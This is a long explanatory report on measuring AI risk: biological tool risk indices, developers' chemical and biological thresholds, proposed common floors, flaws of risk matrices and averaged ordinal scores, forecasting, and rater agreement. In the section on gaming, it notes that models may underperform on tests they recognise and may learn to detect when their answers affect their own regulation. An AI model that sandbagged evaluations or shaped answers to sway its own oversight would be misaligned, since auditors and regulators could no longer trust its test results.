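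The ratings also age quickly, since most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND is therefore developing a successor, which its *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes as a continuously updated platform. The platform will eventually search the web for new tools automatically. A specialised language model will process their technical descriptions and help with the first screening, and experts will review the tools that need closer attention.

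Automation makes frequent updates practical but adds a source of error that the original Index did not have. Like Mylius's incident classifier, a screening model will sometimes disagree with human judgement, and if it wrongly screens out a dangerous tool, the experts may never see that tool. The Observatory's staff could estimate how often this happens by asking experts to review a random sample of the tools the model screened out.

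### Separating the actor from the harm

In February 2026 RAND published a scoring method with a narrower scope, *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Design*. Marshall and colleagues describe a tool with one component that scores how dangerous a given biological modification would be and another that scores the capacity of the actor who attempts it.

Rating severity and rating actor capacity require different knowledge. A biologist may know how harmful a change would be but know little about what criminals or small groups can do, while a security analyst may have the opposite problem. With separate scores, each can rate the part they understand. And if AI agents make a task easier for beginners, the panel only has to revise the actor capacity score.

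Anyone who builds such a scale has to state whether a higher actor level means more skill or less. "Actor capacity 4" could mean that the attacker is highly skilled, or that the danger is high because hardly any skill is needed. A panel that confused the two would reverse its results. An anchor such as "4, a person with no scientific training could do this" removes the ambiguity.

Separate scores also show whether to expect many small offences by beginners or a few serious ones by experts, which call for different precautions.

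### Developers' thresholds as short scales

AI companies use a cruder anchored scale to decide which safeguards a model needs. Each threshold is a sentence describing a dangerous ability, and a model has either reached it or not. Anterola and colleagues collected the wording that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind used for chemical and biological misuse in the frameworks current in mid-2026. The table splits each company's lower threshold into the parts discussed above.

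| Part | Anthropic, CB-1 | OpenAI, High | Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | "'Novice' actors" | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
| Help | "Significantly help" | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "Uplift in reference scenarios" |
| Compared with | Unspecified | Tools available in 2021 | Depends on the scenarios |
| Outcome | Weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | "Known biological or chemical threats" | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" |

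(CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, so Google DeepMind's threshold also covers other weapons.)

Anterola and colleagues think the three sentences describe roughly the same thing, but the companies define the user by different qualities. Anthropic refers to technical background, OpenAI to inexperience and Google DeepMind to resources. A model that helped only a wealthy amateur, or only a retired chemist with no savings, could reach one company's threshold and not another's.

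"Basic technical backgrounds" is also broad. *AI and biological risk* reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's threshold referred to people with an undergraduate background in STEM (science, technology, engineering or mathematics). This sets a level of education but not a particular field, so it covers both a microbiology graduate and a civil engineer. A model might add little to the microbiologist's knowledge but a great deal to the engineer's.

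The phrase "significantly help" doesn't specify an amount of help or how to measure it. Suppose that a model raises one person's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2% and another's from 40% to 70%. The first person's chance doubles, which would add one success in a thousand attempts. The second person's chance grows by a factor of 1.75, which would add 300. Someone who thinks in ratios would therefore say that the model helped the first person more, while someone who thinks in percentage points would choose the second.

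OpenAI defines the baseline most clearly, by comparing the model with tools from 2021. Because the date is fixed, a developer can't argue that a model adds little because last year's model was almost as good. However, the comparison is less useful for judging what a release would change today, when an attacker could use other models.

The outcomes are defined just as poorly. Under California's law on advanced AI, a risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage. On the severity scale that Saeri and colleagues used, catastrophic physical harm began at a million deaths. A company that writes only "catastrophic" could mean either threshold, or something in between.

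At the next level up, Anthropic's CB-2 refers to expert-backed teams and damage far beyond that of COVID-19. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers a model that lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or a model that can complete the whole process without human help. Google DeepMind has no second level. COVID-19 is a vivid anchor, but raters may disagree on whether to compare deaths or economic losses, and on how much worse "far beyond" is.

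Anthropic has acknowledged the problem with its own wording. Anterola and colleagues recount that when the company released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said it was hard to be confident whether a model passes CB-1. It also wrote that on a literal reading of CB-2, "many models already" give significant help. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.7 had not crossed CB-2 because it considered the literal reading a poor match for the risk it had in mind. It said it would probably revise the text. An outsider who applied the published sentence literally would have concluded that the model had crossed CB-2.

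Anthropic's policy also no longer specifies in advance which test results would show that a model has crossed the threshold. Instead, the company must make a compelling argument about the risk when it assesses each model. A panel that defined its levels after seeing the items would have the same problem, because nobody could rule out that the answer had influenced the definition.

The vague wording makes comparisons between companies unreliable. Marshall and colleagues report that by mid-2026 Anthropic was applying its stricter protections to Claude Opus 4.8, without placing it above CB-2, and OpenAI was treating GPT-5.5 as High. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its threshold, though Gemini 3 Pro had reached an earlier alert level. Google's models may have been less helpful to attackers, or its threshold may have been harder to reach. (OpenAI and Anthropic had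 also acted partly as a precaution, without firm evidence that their models had crossed the line.)

### A proposal for a common floor

Anterola and colleagues propose that companies share a minimum threshold and a procedure for measuring it. Each company could set stricter limits for itself, but an outside auditor could check all of them against the same floor. For misuse, the proposal starts from expected harm:

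expected harm = *N* × *P* × *h*

Here *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* the chance that one succeeds and *h* the harm from a success. The harm due to AI is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it. Of the parts of misuse potential, availability mainly affects *N*, uplift mainly affects *P*, and the outcome determines *h*.

The researchers also adjust for how a company releases a model, setting exposure at 1 for public access and lower for more restricted access. In their illustrative estimate for cyberattacks, public access to the most advanced models of spring 2026 adds $67.9 billion of harm a year. Keeping the added harm below $1 billion a year would mean cutting exposure to about 1.5% of that level. Most of the inputs are the researchers' own assumptions, and the estimate ignores AI's help to defenders, so the 1.5% is a target for auditors to investigate, not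 a measured requirement.

The $1 billion figure comes from the Californian law, where it applies to a single incident, but the researchers compare it with a yearly total. They acknowledge this mismatch and use the figure only as a rough reference point.

The proposed floor for cyberattacks uses a simulated company network rather than these dollar estimates. A complete attack on the network takes 32 steps, and a model reaches the floor if it completes the attack at a rate distinguishable from zero within a fixed computing budget. No model had done this before 2026, but two models released that April did. GPT-5.5 completed two of ten runs, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed six of ten in a later evaluation, after an initial report of three. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and introduced safeguards, while Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. A common floor would have triggered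 stronger safeguards for both models.

But the statistical rule needs a correction. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, so that one lucky run can't decide the result. With the Clopper–Pearson interval they chose, however, any single success meets this requirement. One success in ten runs gives a lower end of about 0.25% at 95% confidence. A model with a true success rate of 1% would therefore trigger the floor about 10% of the time in ten runs, and about 63% of the time in a hundred. Requiring the lower end to exceed 1% would solve this for ten runs, because the model would then need at least two successes, which give a lower end of about 2.5%.

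For biology, the researchers conclude that nobody can set a defensible floor yet. They found no test that covers the whole process, that independent groups have validated and that current models have not already mastered. There are also too few past attacks to check experts' estimates against. The researchers instead specify how a future floor would work. Experts would estimate uplift at each stage of an attack, with ranges for their uncertainty, and a computer would combine the estimates in many simulations. The floor would be reached if uplift at the 90th percentile exceeded a ratio fixed in advance, for example a doubling of the chance of success. At least one simulation in ten would then show a doubling, though the typical simulation might show much less. The gains would also have to come at the stages that hold attackers back today.

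The doubling follows a signal Anthropic uses in its own trials, in which people attempt a task with and without a model. Scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just short of double. Anterola and colleagues point out that the samples were small and that Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so the gap between 1.97 and 2 may be due to chance. A doubled score also doesn't mean that the chance of success doubles.

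A ratio is an odd choice for a proposal based on expected harm, because the formula depends on the difference between the two chances of success. A rise from 40% to 70% adds far more expected harm than a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, yet only the smaller rise would reach the floor. Ratios have a practical advantage, since experts may find it easier to judge how much a model helps than to estimate a baseline that nobody has observed. A floor could take effect if either the ratio or the estimated number of extra successes exceeds a set limit.

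### How much should panels publish?

Detailed public ratings could help attackers. The Global Risk Index does not name the 57 tools it assessed. In *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) interpret this omission as a deliberate precaution. A list of Red tools would have narrowed an attacker's search from 1,131 candidates to 13.

The secrecy makes the Index harder to use and check. Manlangit and colleagues wanted to find out whether American and British rules covered the riskiest type of tool. Without the tools' names, they built a substitute list from a public database, with 42 protein engineering models from American institutions and 11 from British ones. They could not tell how closely it matched the Index's selection, and the database left out some influential models. They also withheld some of their own data, for the same reason that the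 Index's names are withheld.

Outside checks can also be dangerous. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* argues that testing whether a tool can produce a new biological threat would be too risky and expensive, and suggests that governments regularly survey the published literature instead. Other researchers can check the survey without repeating the experiments, but it will miss abilities that nobody has written about.

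The objection is much weaker for the anchors. An anchor such as "A person with an undergraduate degree could use this" gives an attacker no instructions and names no tool. Panels can publish the levels, the rules for combining scores, the raters' qualifications and how closely they agreed, while showing tool names, test questions and detailed reasons only to vetted reviewers. The Observatory will similarly publish summaries and give trusted governments more detailed assessments. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report shows that an outside group can read an internal version and publish its verdict. Governments should not be the only vetted reviewers, because they may have reasons to play down or exaggerate a risk.

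Gaming is a more serious worry for published thresholds. If a developer knows the test and the threshold, it can train a model to score just below the threshold without making it safer. Anterola and colleagues note that models may also underperform on a test they recognise. Auditors can make gaming harder by keeping the questions secret and replacing them often, even if the definition of the level stays public.

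Vague thresholds are at least as easy to game as precise ones. A company that has promised to act when a model can "significantly help" a novice can wait for the test result and then decide that the help was not significant, without manipulating the test. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, considers company frameworks useful but unstandardised, and thinks the governance of advanced AI depends too much on voluntary restraint. With a precise public anchor, outsiders can at least check whether a company has kept its promise.

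The Observatory's planned calculator will raise the same issue on a smaller scale. Developers of biological tools will enter a tool's characteristics and their release plans, and receive a risk rating with suggested safeguards. A developer can lower a high rating by restricting access, which the calculator should encourage, or by describing the same tool more modestly. RAND does not intend the result as a safety certificate. A funder or regulator that treated it as one would have to ask for evidence behind each answer.

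## From ratings to rankings, and when to ask for numbers instead

Governments and companies can't act on every risk at once, so they usually want a ranking. The quickest way to get one is to treat the level numbers as quantities and average, add or multiply them. Doing so can rank a small risk above one that is thousands of times larger, and readers couldn't spot the mistake from the finished list.

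### What levels allow

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) describes four types of scale that the psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished by the calculations they allow. A nominal scale only separates kinds, such as apples and pears. An ordinal scale, such as a severity scale, also puts its categories in order. An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, has equal steps, so differences can be compared. A ratio scale, such as weight, also has a true zero, so one thing can be twice as heavy as another.

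Analysts can count how many raters chose each severity level, find the median, or report the share who chose level 4 or above, but sums and products of the levels have no defined meaning. Krisper points out that nobody would multiply the words "high risk" by "moderate impact", yet people readily do so once the words have numbers.

Averaging also fails because the level numbers only mark an order. If five raters judge two cyberattacks, numbering the top two levels 10 and 20 instead of 4 and 5 would preserve that order but could change which attack has the higher average.

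| | Attack X | Attack Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2, 2, 2, 4, 4 |
| Mean | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Mean with the top levels numbered 10 and 20 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| Median | 3 | 2 |
| Share at the top two levels | 0% | 40% |

X has the higher mean under the usual numbering and Y under the new one, although no rater has changed an answer. The median and the share do not depend on the numbering, but the median ranks X first and the share ranks Y first. A panel that worries mainly about severe outcomes should use the share, and should state that choice before it sees the ratings.

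### The MIT dashboard's average

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* is an online chart of the Delphi study's results. Its horizontal axis shows "expected severity", where *p*₁ to *p*₅ are the probabilities that the experts gave the five levels:

expected severity = 1*p*₁ + 2*p*₂ + 3*p*₃ + 4*p*₄ + 5*p*₅

In MIT FutureTech's example, a risk has a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% of minor, 30% of substantial, 15% of severe and 5% of catastrophic. Its expected severity is 2.55. The vertical axis shows the probability of substantial harm or worse, which is 30 + 15 + 5 = 50%.

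The vertical figure is sound, because probabilities are on a ratio scale and analysts can add them. The horizontal figure is meaningful only if every step between levels is the same size. The table repeats the example with an illustrative loss for each level, from within the study's financial bands.

| Level | Probability | Illustrative loss | Adds to expected severity | Adds to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
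| 1 | 20% | $1,000 | 0.20 | $200 |
| 2 | 30% | $100,000 | 0.60 | $30,000 |
| 3 | 30% | $10 million | 0.90 | $3 million |
| 4 | 15% | $1 billion | 0.60 | $150 million |
| 5 | 5% | $100 billion | 0.25 | $5 billion |

The 5% chance of catastrophe supplies about a tenth of the expected severity but 97% of the expected loss.

Two very different risks can therefore have the same score. A risk that is certain to reach level 3 has an expected severity of 3.0, and so does a risk with an even chance of level 1 or level 5. With the losses in the table, the certain risk costs $10 million and the uncertain one has an expected cost of $50 billion, 5,000 times as much. The chart's other axis, the chance of substantial harm, is 100% for the certain risk and only 50% for the uncertain one, so the chart would show the certain risk as more urgent.

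Where a scale has numeric anchors, analysts can avoid this by calculating with the anchors' dollar values instead of the level numbers. The risk in MIT FutureTech's example has an expected loss of at least $5 billion, calculated from the bottom of each band. Analysts can't do this with the Delphi study's own results, because an expert who chose level 5 might have been thinking of deaths or lost elections rather than dollars.

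### Three risks at 3.49

The problem occurs in the study's real results. Saeri and colleagues report a mean severity of 3.49 for each of three risks: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and competitive dynamics. But the panel put the chances of catastrophe from these risks at 21.5%, 21.0% and 16.6%, respectively.

Small changes lower down the scale can hide such a gap. If a risk has a 21.5% chance of level 5 and 4.9 percentage points of that move down to level 4, the mean falls by 0.049. Moving another 4.9 points from level 2 up to level 3 returns the mean to its original value. With the illustrative losses above, the first change removes about $4.9 billion of expected loss and the second adds about $485,000.

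The 95% intervals for the three probabilities overlap, so part of the gap may be due to chance, and different experts rated each risk. But the ranking by mean severity rests on much smaller gaps. Power centralisation came next with 3.47 and false information with 3.44, although its chance of catastrophe was only 12.8%. From the means alone, a reader would think the five risks were practically equal.

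The means also make the benefit the panel expected from safeguards look smaller than it was. With pragmatic mitigations, mean severity fell by between 0.36 and 0.53 points on a five-point scale, while the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics more than halved. Saeri and colleagues print the probability of catastrophe beside the mean for their top five risks, and any panel that publishes a mean should do the same.

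### Risk matrices

Many organisations ask for separate ratings of likelihood and severity and combine them in a grid called a risk matrix. Each cell has a colour or a score, and the score is often the product of the two ratings. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, noted that people used such grids for terrorism, road building and climate change, although little research had tested whether they improve decisions.

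A matrix can reverse the true order of two risks. In this invented example, likelihood level 1 is below 1%, level 2 is from 1% to just under 10%, and level 3 is 10% or more. The loss levels come from the MIT scale, where level 3 is $1 million to $100 million and level 4 is $100 million to $10 billion.

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 11%, level 3 | 9%, level 2 |
| Loss | $2 million, level 3 | $9 billion, level 4 |
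| Matrix score | 3 × 3 = 9 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Expected loss | $220,000 | $810 million |

Risk A gets the higher score, even though Risk B's expected loss is about 3,700 times greater. Their likelihoods are nearly equal but fall on either side of a boundary. Their losses are only one level apart, despite differing by a factor of 4,500.

Krisper retells an example from Cox that uses the risk matrix in an American military standard. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both count as frequent, but an ounce is a negligible spill and ten pounds is a marginal or critical one. The matrix therefore rates the small spills "medium" and the weekly spill "high", even though the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week.

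Changing the formula can prevent some reversals. In the invented matrix, one likelihood step multiplies the probability by about ten, and one loss step multiplies the loss by about a hundred. A loss step is therefore worth two likelihood steps, so a better score is the likelihood level plus twice the loss level. Risk A then scores 3 + 6 = 9 and Risk B scores 2 + 8 = 10, which puts them in the right order. This formula works because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original quantities, and it requires bands that widen by a constant ratio.

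No formula can recover the differences between risks in the same cell. A 1% chance of losing $100 million and a 9.9% chance of losing $9.9 billion are both rated likelihood level 2 and loss level 4, but their expected losses are $1 million and about $980 million. Cox calls this range compression, and estimates that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps fewer than one in ten.

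Cox's most serious criticism of risk matrices applies when more severe hazards are less frequent. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain the argument with a two-by-two grid. Suppose that frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, that "high" begins at 0.5, and that frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with a severity of 0.1 has a frequency of 0.65. The matrix rates it "medium" because only its frequency is high, and its risk is 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.065. A hazard with a severity and frequency of 0.375 is low on both, so the matrix rates it "low", but its risk is 0.141. Every "medium" hazard on this line has a lower risk than every "low" one, so ranking them at random would be more accurate than using the matrix.

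AI risks may well follow this pattern, since small frauds happen daily and no AI system has yet caused a mass-casualty disaster. But the effect could be milder in practice than in Cox's example. Vatanpour and colleagues tested the argument on 12 infections that people can catch from donated blood, using Canadian data. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation of −0.81, yet every infection rated "medium" posed a greater risk than every one rated "low". The researchers found reversals only after generating extra data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. Even so, the "low" category covered a thousandfold range of risk. The test also somewhat favoured the matrix, because the researchers used logarithmic bands and assigned the severity figures themselves.

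### The case for keeping the matrix

Talbot (2018) lists the same flaws but defends matrices as a way to get timely results from a workshop and to show complex risk data at a glance. Talbot also objects that the matrices critics tested were badly designed. Vatanpour and colleagues oppose abandoning matrices because filling one in can start a useful discussion about what might go wrong. They insist that the resulting colour should inform a decision, not replace it.

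Speed is a fair argument for using levels. A panel can sort 200 risks into a grid in an afternoon, but it could hardly estimate 200 probabilities and losses carefully in that time. It might use levels to pick out 20 risks for closer study, as long as it keeps any risk with a very high severity level, regardless of its combined score. This rule would have kept Risk B in the example above.

The evidence that matrices communicate well is weaker. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments with 2,699 people, using flood risks and the likelihood bands from Britain's National Risk Register. Matrices were not always better than a short paragraph of text. Each band in the register is five times as likely as the one below, and people understood the matrix better when its levels were labelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead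 of 1 to 5. The participants were members of the public, so risk managers who use matrices every week might do better.

*The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, which explains the European Food Safety Authority's approach, says that matrices make an assessment more consistent and easier to follow. But it also recommends defining every output unambiguously, and preferably quantitatively. The outputs therefore need anchors as well as the two inputs, because if "red" is undefined, two people can agree on both ratings and still disagree about what to do.

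### Asking for the number itself

The alternative is to ask experts directly for the probability and size of the loss. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* supposes that AI lets an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and that a study of how attacks work in practice also finds significant results. Under those assumptions, it estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. This would mean about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion in damage.

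On the likelihood scale above, 0.1% and 0.6% are both at level 1, so a matrix would not show the sixfold increase. The figures also let readers challenge the assumptions behind them. If an extra 0.5% chance of an epidemic adds 10,000 expected deaths, the implied toll is about 2 million deaths per epidemic, and $120 billion for 10,000 deaths implies $12 million per death. Specialists and forecasters who reviewed the work gave similar median ranges, but with high uncertainty.

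Murray and colleagues asked for numbers in the workshop on criminal malware described earlier, and linked the answers to test results. They used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles for AI models, which measures each puzzle's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. The researchers chose five puzzles with times from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, the experts imagined a language model that could solve this puzzle but nothing harder, and estimated the criminals' chance of making working malware with that model's help. The researchers told them that the chance without a model was 25%, a figure from professional forecasters.

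The experts thought that the models of the time, such as GPT-4o and o1, raised the chance to between 30% and 35%. For a model that could solve the hardest puzzles, they put it between 40% and 65%. Since models have now completed the simulated network attack described in the previous section, the higher range is probably more relevant today.

The width of that range came largely from a disagreement between the workshop's two discussion groups. For a puzzle that had taken humans about four hours, three experts in Group A settled on 55% to 60%, while two in Group B both settled on 33%. Group A reasoned that many criminal gangs have little technical skill, so a model this good would help them a great deal. Group B replied that real malware development is messier than a puzzle, and that few people know how to get good work out of a language model. On the uplift scale for the chess app in the previous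 section, Group B's increase of 8 points would be level 2 and Group A's of about 33 points would be level 3. That one-level gap would have made a large disagreement look small. The groups' reasons suggest an experiment to settle it, in which people attempt the real task with and without a model.

Numerical estimates have their own biases. The experts saw the puzzles in order of difficulty, and some felt pressure to raise their estimate each time. Shuffling the order would have helped. The experts also asked how well defended the company was and how long the criminals had, which shows that a question asking for a number still needs to specify the scenario precisely. The workshop took two hours to cover one step of a six-step attack, which is the strongest practical argument for quick ratings.

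### From one estimate to a whole risk model

Murray and Papadatos, two of the researchers behind that workshop, also helped write *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a broader assessment published in September 2026 by SaferAI, a French non-profit. Jackson, Raman and colleagues draw on a meeting of 22 experts to examine the obstacles to calculating AI risk from start to finish. Many of them build risk models and want more of them, but they are frank about the difficulties.

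One difficulty is that the steps of an attack are not independent. An AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose an attack has three steps, each with a 50% chance of success. The whole attack succeeds 12.5% of the time if the steps are independent, but 50% of the time if the same skill decides all three. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models assume independence. Estimating the connections is laborious, because five quantities form 10 pairs and ten form 45.

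Risk models also cover only the scenarios somebody thought to include, so their totals tend to be lower bounds. A lower bound can help a government compare safeguards, but it cannot show that a risk is below an acceptable limit.

Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement on order can matter more than agreement on size. One model might estimate that three safeguards prevent $10 billion, $5 billion and $1 billion of damage a year, and another might put the figures at $500 million, $200 million and $100 million. The estimates are far apart, but both models rank the safeguards in the same order. This is reassuring only if the models have different foundations, because two models that rely on the same seven experts will tend to share mistakes.

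The workshop's participants were sceptical of very detailed models while data are so poor, but saw value in combining several weak sources to get at least the order of magnitude. Such an estimate is similar to a rating on an anchored scale whose levels each cover a tenfold range. The main difference is that the estimate keeps its unit, so an analyst can multiply it by a probability without inventing distances between levels.

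Experts are scarce, so some researchers have begun asking language models for estimates instead. Jackson and colleagues describe early results as promising because the models' estimates often resemble those of human experts. But these experts disagree with each other, so resembling them is weak evidence of accuracy. Asking AI systems how dangerous AI systems are is also circular, and this will become a more serious problem if models learn to detect when their answers affect their own regulation.

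### Questions with an answer

A panel can find out whose numbers to trust by including questions whose answers will become known. For example, it could ask, "Will a listed company report a loss of more than $1 billion from a single cyberattack before the end of 2027?" The answer will be known within a few months of that date, whereas "How severe is the cyber threat?" will never have a definite answer.

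A common way to score such answers is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event doesn't happen, someone who gave it a 20% chance scores 0.04, and someone who gave it 60% scores 0.36. People can't improve their expected score by misreporting what they believe.

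The outcome of one question reveals little about an expert's judgement, especially when the event is rare. If one expert gives a catastrophe by 2030 a 20% chance and another gives it 1%, they give a quiet five years chances of 80% and 99%. A quiet five years is therefore only 1.24 times as likely under the second forecast as under the first, which is weak evidence that the second expert is better. Panels therefore need dozens of smaller questions about events such as costly attacks or new model abilities. Doing well on these is evidence of good judgement, though it doesn't prove that someone can judge an unprecedented catastrophe.

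### Comparing two at a time

Some harms can't be estimated in any unit or checked against a later event. For these, a panel can show raters two items and ask which is worse. Most people find this easier than choosing a level, and it avoids the long rankings that testers of the Delphi survey found artificial.

The study's 24 risks form 276 pairs. If each of its 272 experts had judged 20 pairs, every pair would have received about 20 judgements. Analysts often use the Bradley–Terry model to turn such judgements into a scale. It gives each item a strength *s*, and raters choose item *i* over item *j* with probability *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ). If 75% of raters think losing free elections is worse than losing privacy, lost elections have three times the strength of lost privacy. If 75% also think losing privacy is worse than a flood of toxic content, the model predicts that 90% will rank lost elections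 above toxic content. If only 60% actually did, that would suggest raters were judging different qualities in different pairs.

Strength measures how reliably raters judge one harm to be worse than another, not how much worse it is. Everyone would agree that 1,001 deaths are worse than 1,000, so the model would give them vastly different strengths. Paired comparisons also don't show how severe any item is in absolute terms, so the worst item on a list might still be trivial. A panel can partly fix this by adding past disasters whose harm is known to the list as anchors.

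### Experts, forecasters and two meanings of catastrophe

Even direct probabilities are hard to compare when studies define the event differently. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked specialists and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) about disasters up to 2100. According to the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%. The Delphi panel's figure is 2,150 times higher, but it covers dangerous capabilities alone.

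The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. The Delphi scale required a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion, or comparable harm in another area. The two exercises also asked different kinds of people. Saeri and colleagues give a range of 0.01% to 0.35% for tournament estimates by 2030. The upper figure probably comes from the specialists. If so, we can roughly separate the effect of the definition from the effect of who was asked.

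| Who answered | About 800 million deaths | Level 5 on the Delphi scale |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.01% | No estimate |
| Specialists | 0.35% | 21.5% (dangerous capabilities) |

Under the tournament's definition, the specialists' estimate was 35 times the superforecasters'. Both groups answered the same question at the same time, so this difference comes from who was answering. Among specialists, the Delphi estimate was about 61 times the tournament estimate, and multiplying 35 by 61 gives roughly the full 2,150-fold gap. By this calculation, the definition accounts for somewhat more of the gap than the choice of people does.

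But the factor of 61 also reflects other differences between the two studies. The tournament took place before the release of ChatGPT, and the Delphi survey three years later. The Delphi experts had volunteered and rated only risks in their own field. The Delphi study also reports means, while tournament results are usually medians. If nine people say 0.1% and one says 50%, the median is 0.1% and the mean is about 5%, so this difference alone could explain a good part of the factor.

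The gap does seem to narrow when the definitions match more closely. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues consider their panel's judgements broadly consistent with forecasts on such platforms, to within a factor of ten, which is still a wide enough margin to separate 2% from 20%.

Researchers disagree about which group to believe. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues that the specialists are more likely to be too pessimistic than the superforecasters are to be too optimistic. Specialists rarely get feedback in their daily work when they are too pessimistic, whereas forecasters earn their status by being right. People who feared one kind of catastrophe also tended to fear the others, which suggests that their forecasts reflected a general outlook as much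 as specific knowledge. The two groups also exchanged arguments before giving their final forecasts, so the specialists had already had a chance to share what they knew.

Superforecasters have mostly proved their skill on questions that were settled within a year or two, and participants in SaferAI's workshop doubted that this skill carries over to highly technical questions about AI. The superforecasters' low figures also depended on how fast they expected AI to advance. When they assumed that AI would match human abilities by 2070, their estimate of the chance that it causes human extinction by 2100 more than quadrupled. Anyone who uses their 2022 forecasts today has to allow for how much AI has improved since.

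The empty cell in the table would be easy to fill. Researchers could give the Delphi scale to a group of superforecasters and, in the same month, ask half of a specialist panel about a million deaths and the other half about 800 million. If the risk, deadline and method of averaging were the same for everyone, any remaining differences could only come from the people or the definition.

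## Do anchors make experts agree?

Most research on whether anchors help comes from staff appraisals and computer security rather than AI. It suggests that adding anchors to an otherwise good scale improves ratings only a little, and that training raters is a better use of effort. Even experienced raters with detailed written criteria often disagree with each other and with their own ratings from a few months earlier.

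The agreement figures in this research need careful reading, because the same set of ratings can score below zero or a perfect 1 depending on which statistic the researchers chose.

### What an agreement figure means

Suppose two raters sort 100 AI incidents into "low" and "high" severity.

| | Rater B: low | Rater B: high |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: low | 80 | 9 |
| Rater A: high | 9 | 2 |

They give the same answer for 82 incidents, so their percentage agreement is 82%. But each of them called 89 incidents low, and two people who handed out 89 "lows" at random would agree about 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

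κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₑ is 0.89² + 0.11², or 0.804, so kappa is only 0.08. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Of the 11 incidents that Rater A called high, Rater B agreed about only two. These serious incidents matter most to a panel looking for rare, severe harms, and the figure of 82% doesn't show how much the raters disagreed about them.

Kappa also depends on the mix of incidents. If both raters had called 41 incidents low and 41 high, with the same 18 disagreements, their agreement would still be 82% but kappa would be 0.64. Comparing kappas from panels that rated very different items is therefore risky. Publishing the whole table, as above, avoids the problem.

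On a scale with more than two levels, the size of a disagreement matters too. Ordinary kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as no closer than a 1 and a 5. Weighted kappa penalises near misses less than large disagreements, often by using the square of the number of levels between the two ratings as the penalty. Krippendorff's alpha similarly compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, but it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, so it suits a panel whose experts rate only the risks they know. The intraclass correlation estimates the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the items. One form of it counts a rater's tendency to score higher than the others as error, while another ignores it.

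Suppose Rater A places four incidents at levels 1, 2, 3 and 4, and Rater B places them at 2, 3, 4 and 5.

| Statistic | Result |
|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 |
| Weighted kappa, squared differences | 0.71 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, equal steps | 0.71 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.77 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1.00 |

None of these results is wrong. If the panel only wants to rank the incidents, the two raters are interchangeable. If a company has promised to act at level 4, they disagree about whether it must act on the third incident. Most of the later rows also assume that all steps between levels are the same size, which is the assumption that makes average severity scores unreliable. (Krippendorff's alpha has an ordinal version that avoids it.)

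### Harsh raters and severe incidents

Rater B in this example is simply harsher than Rater A. Anchors should reduce such differences because they give everyone the same thresholds, but individual habits have a large influence on ratings. In two large samples of workplace ratings, Scullen and colleagues traced an average of 58% of the variation to the rater's own tendencies.

Analysts can estimate these habits and correct for them. A common method, the many-facet Rasch model, describes how likely rater *j* is to put item *i* on level *k* instead of the level below:

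log(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = *s*ᵢ + *h*ⱼ − *t*ₖ

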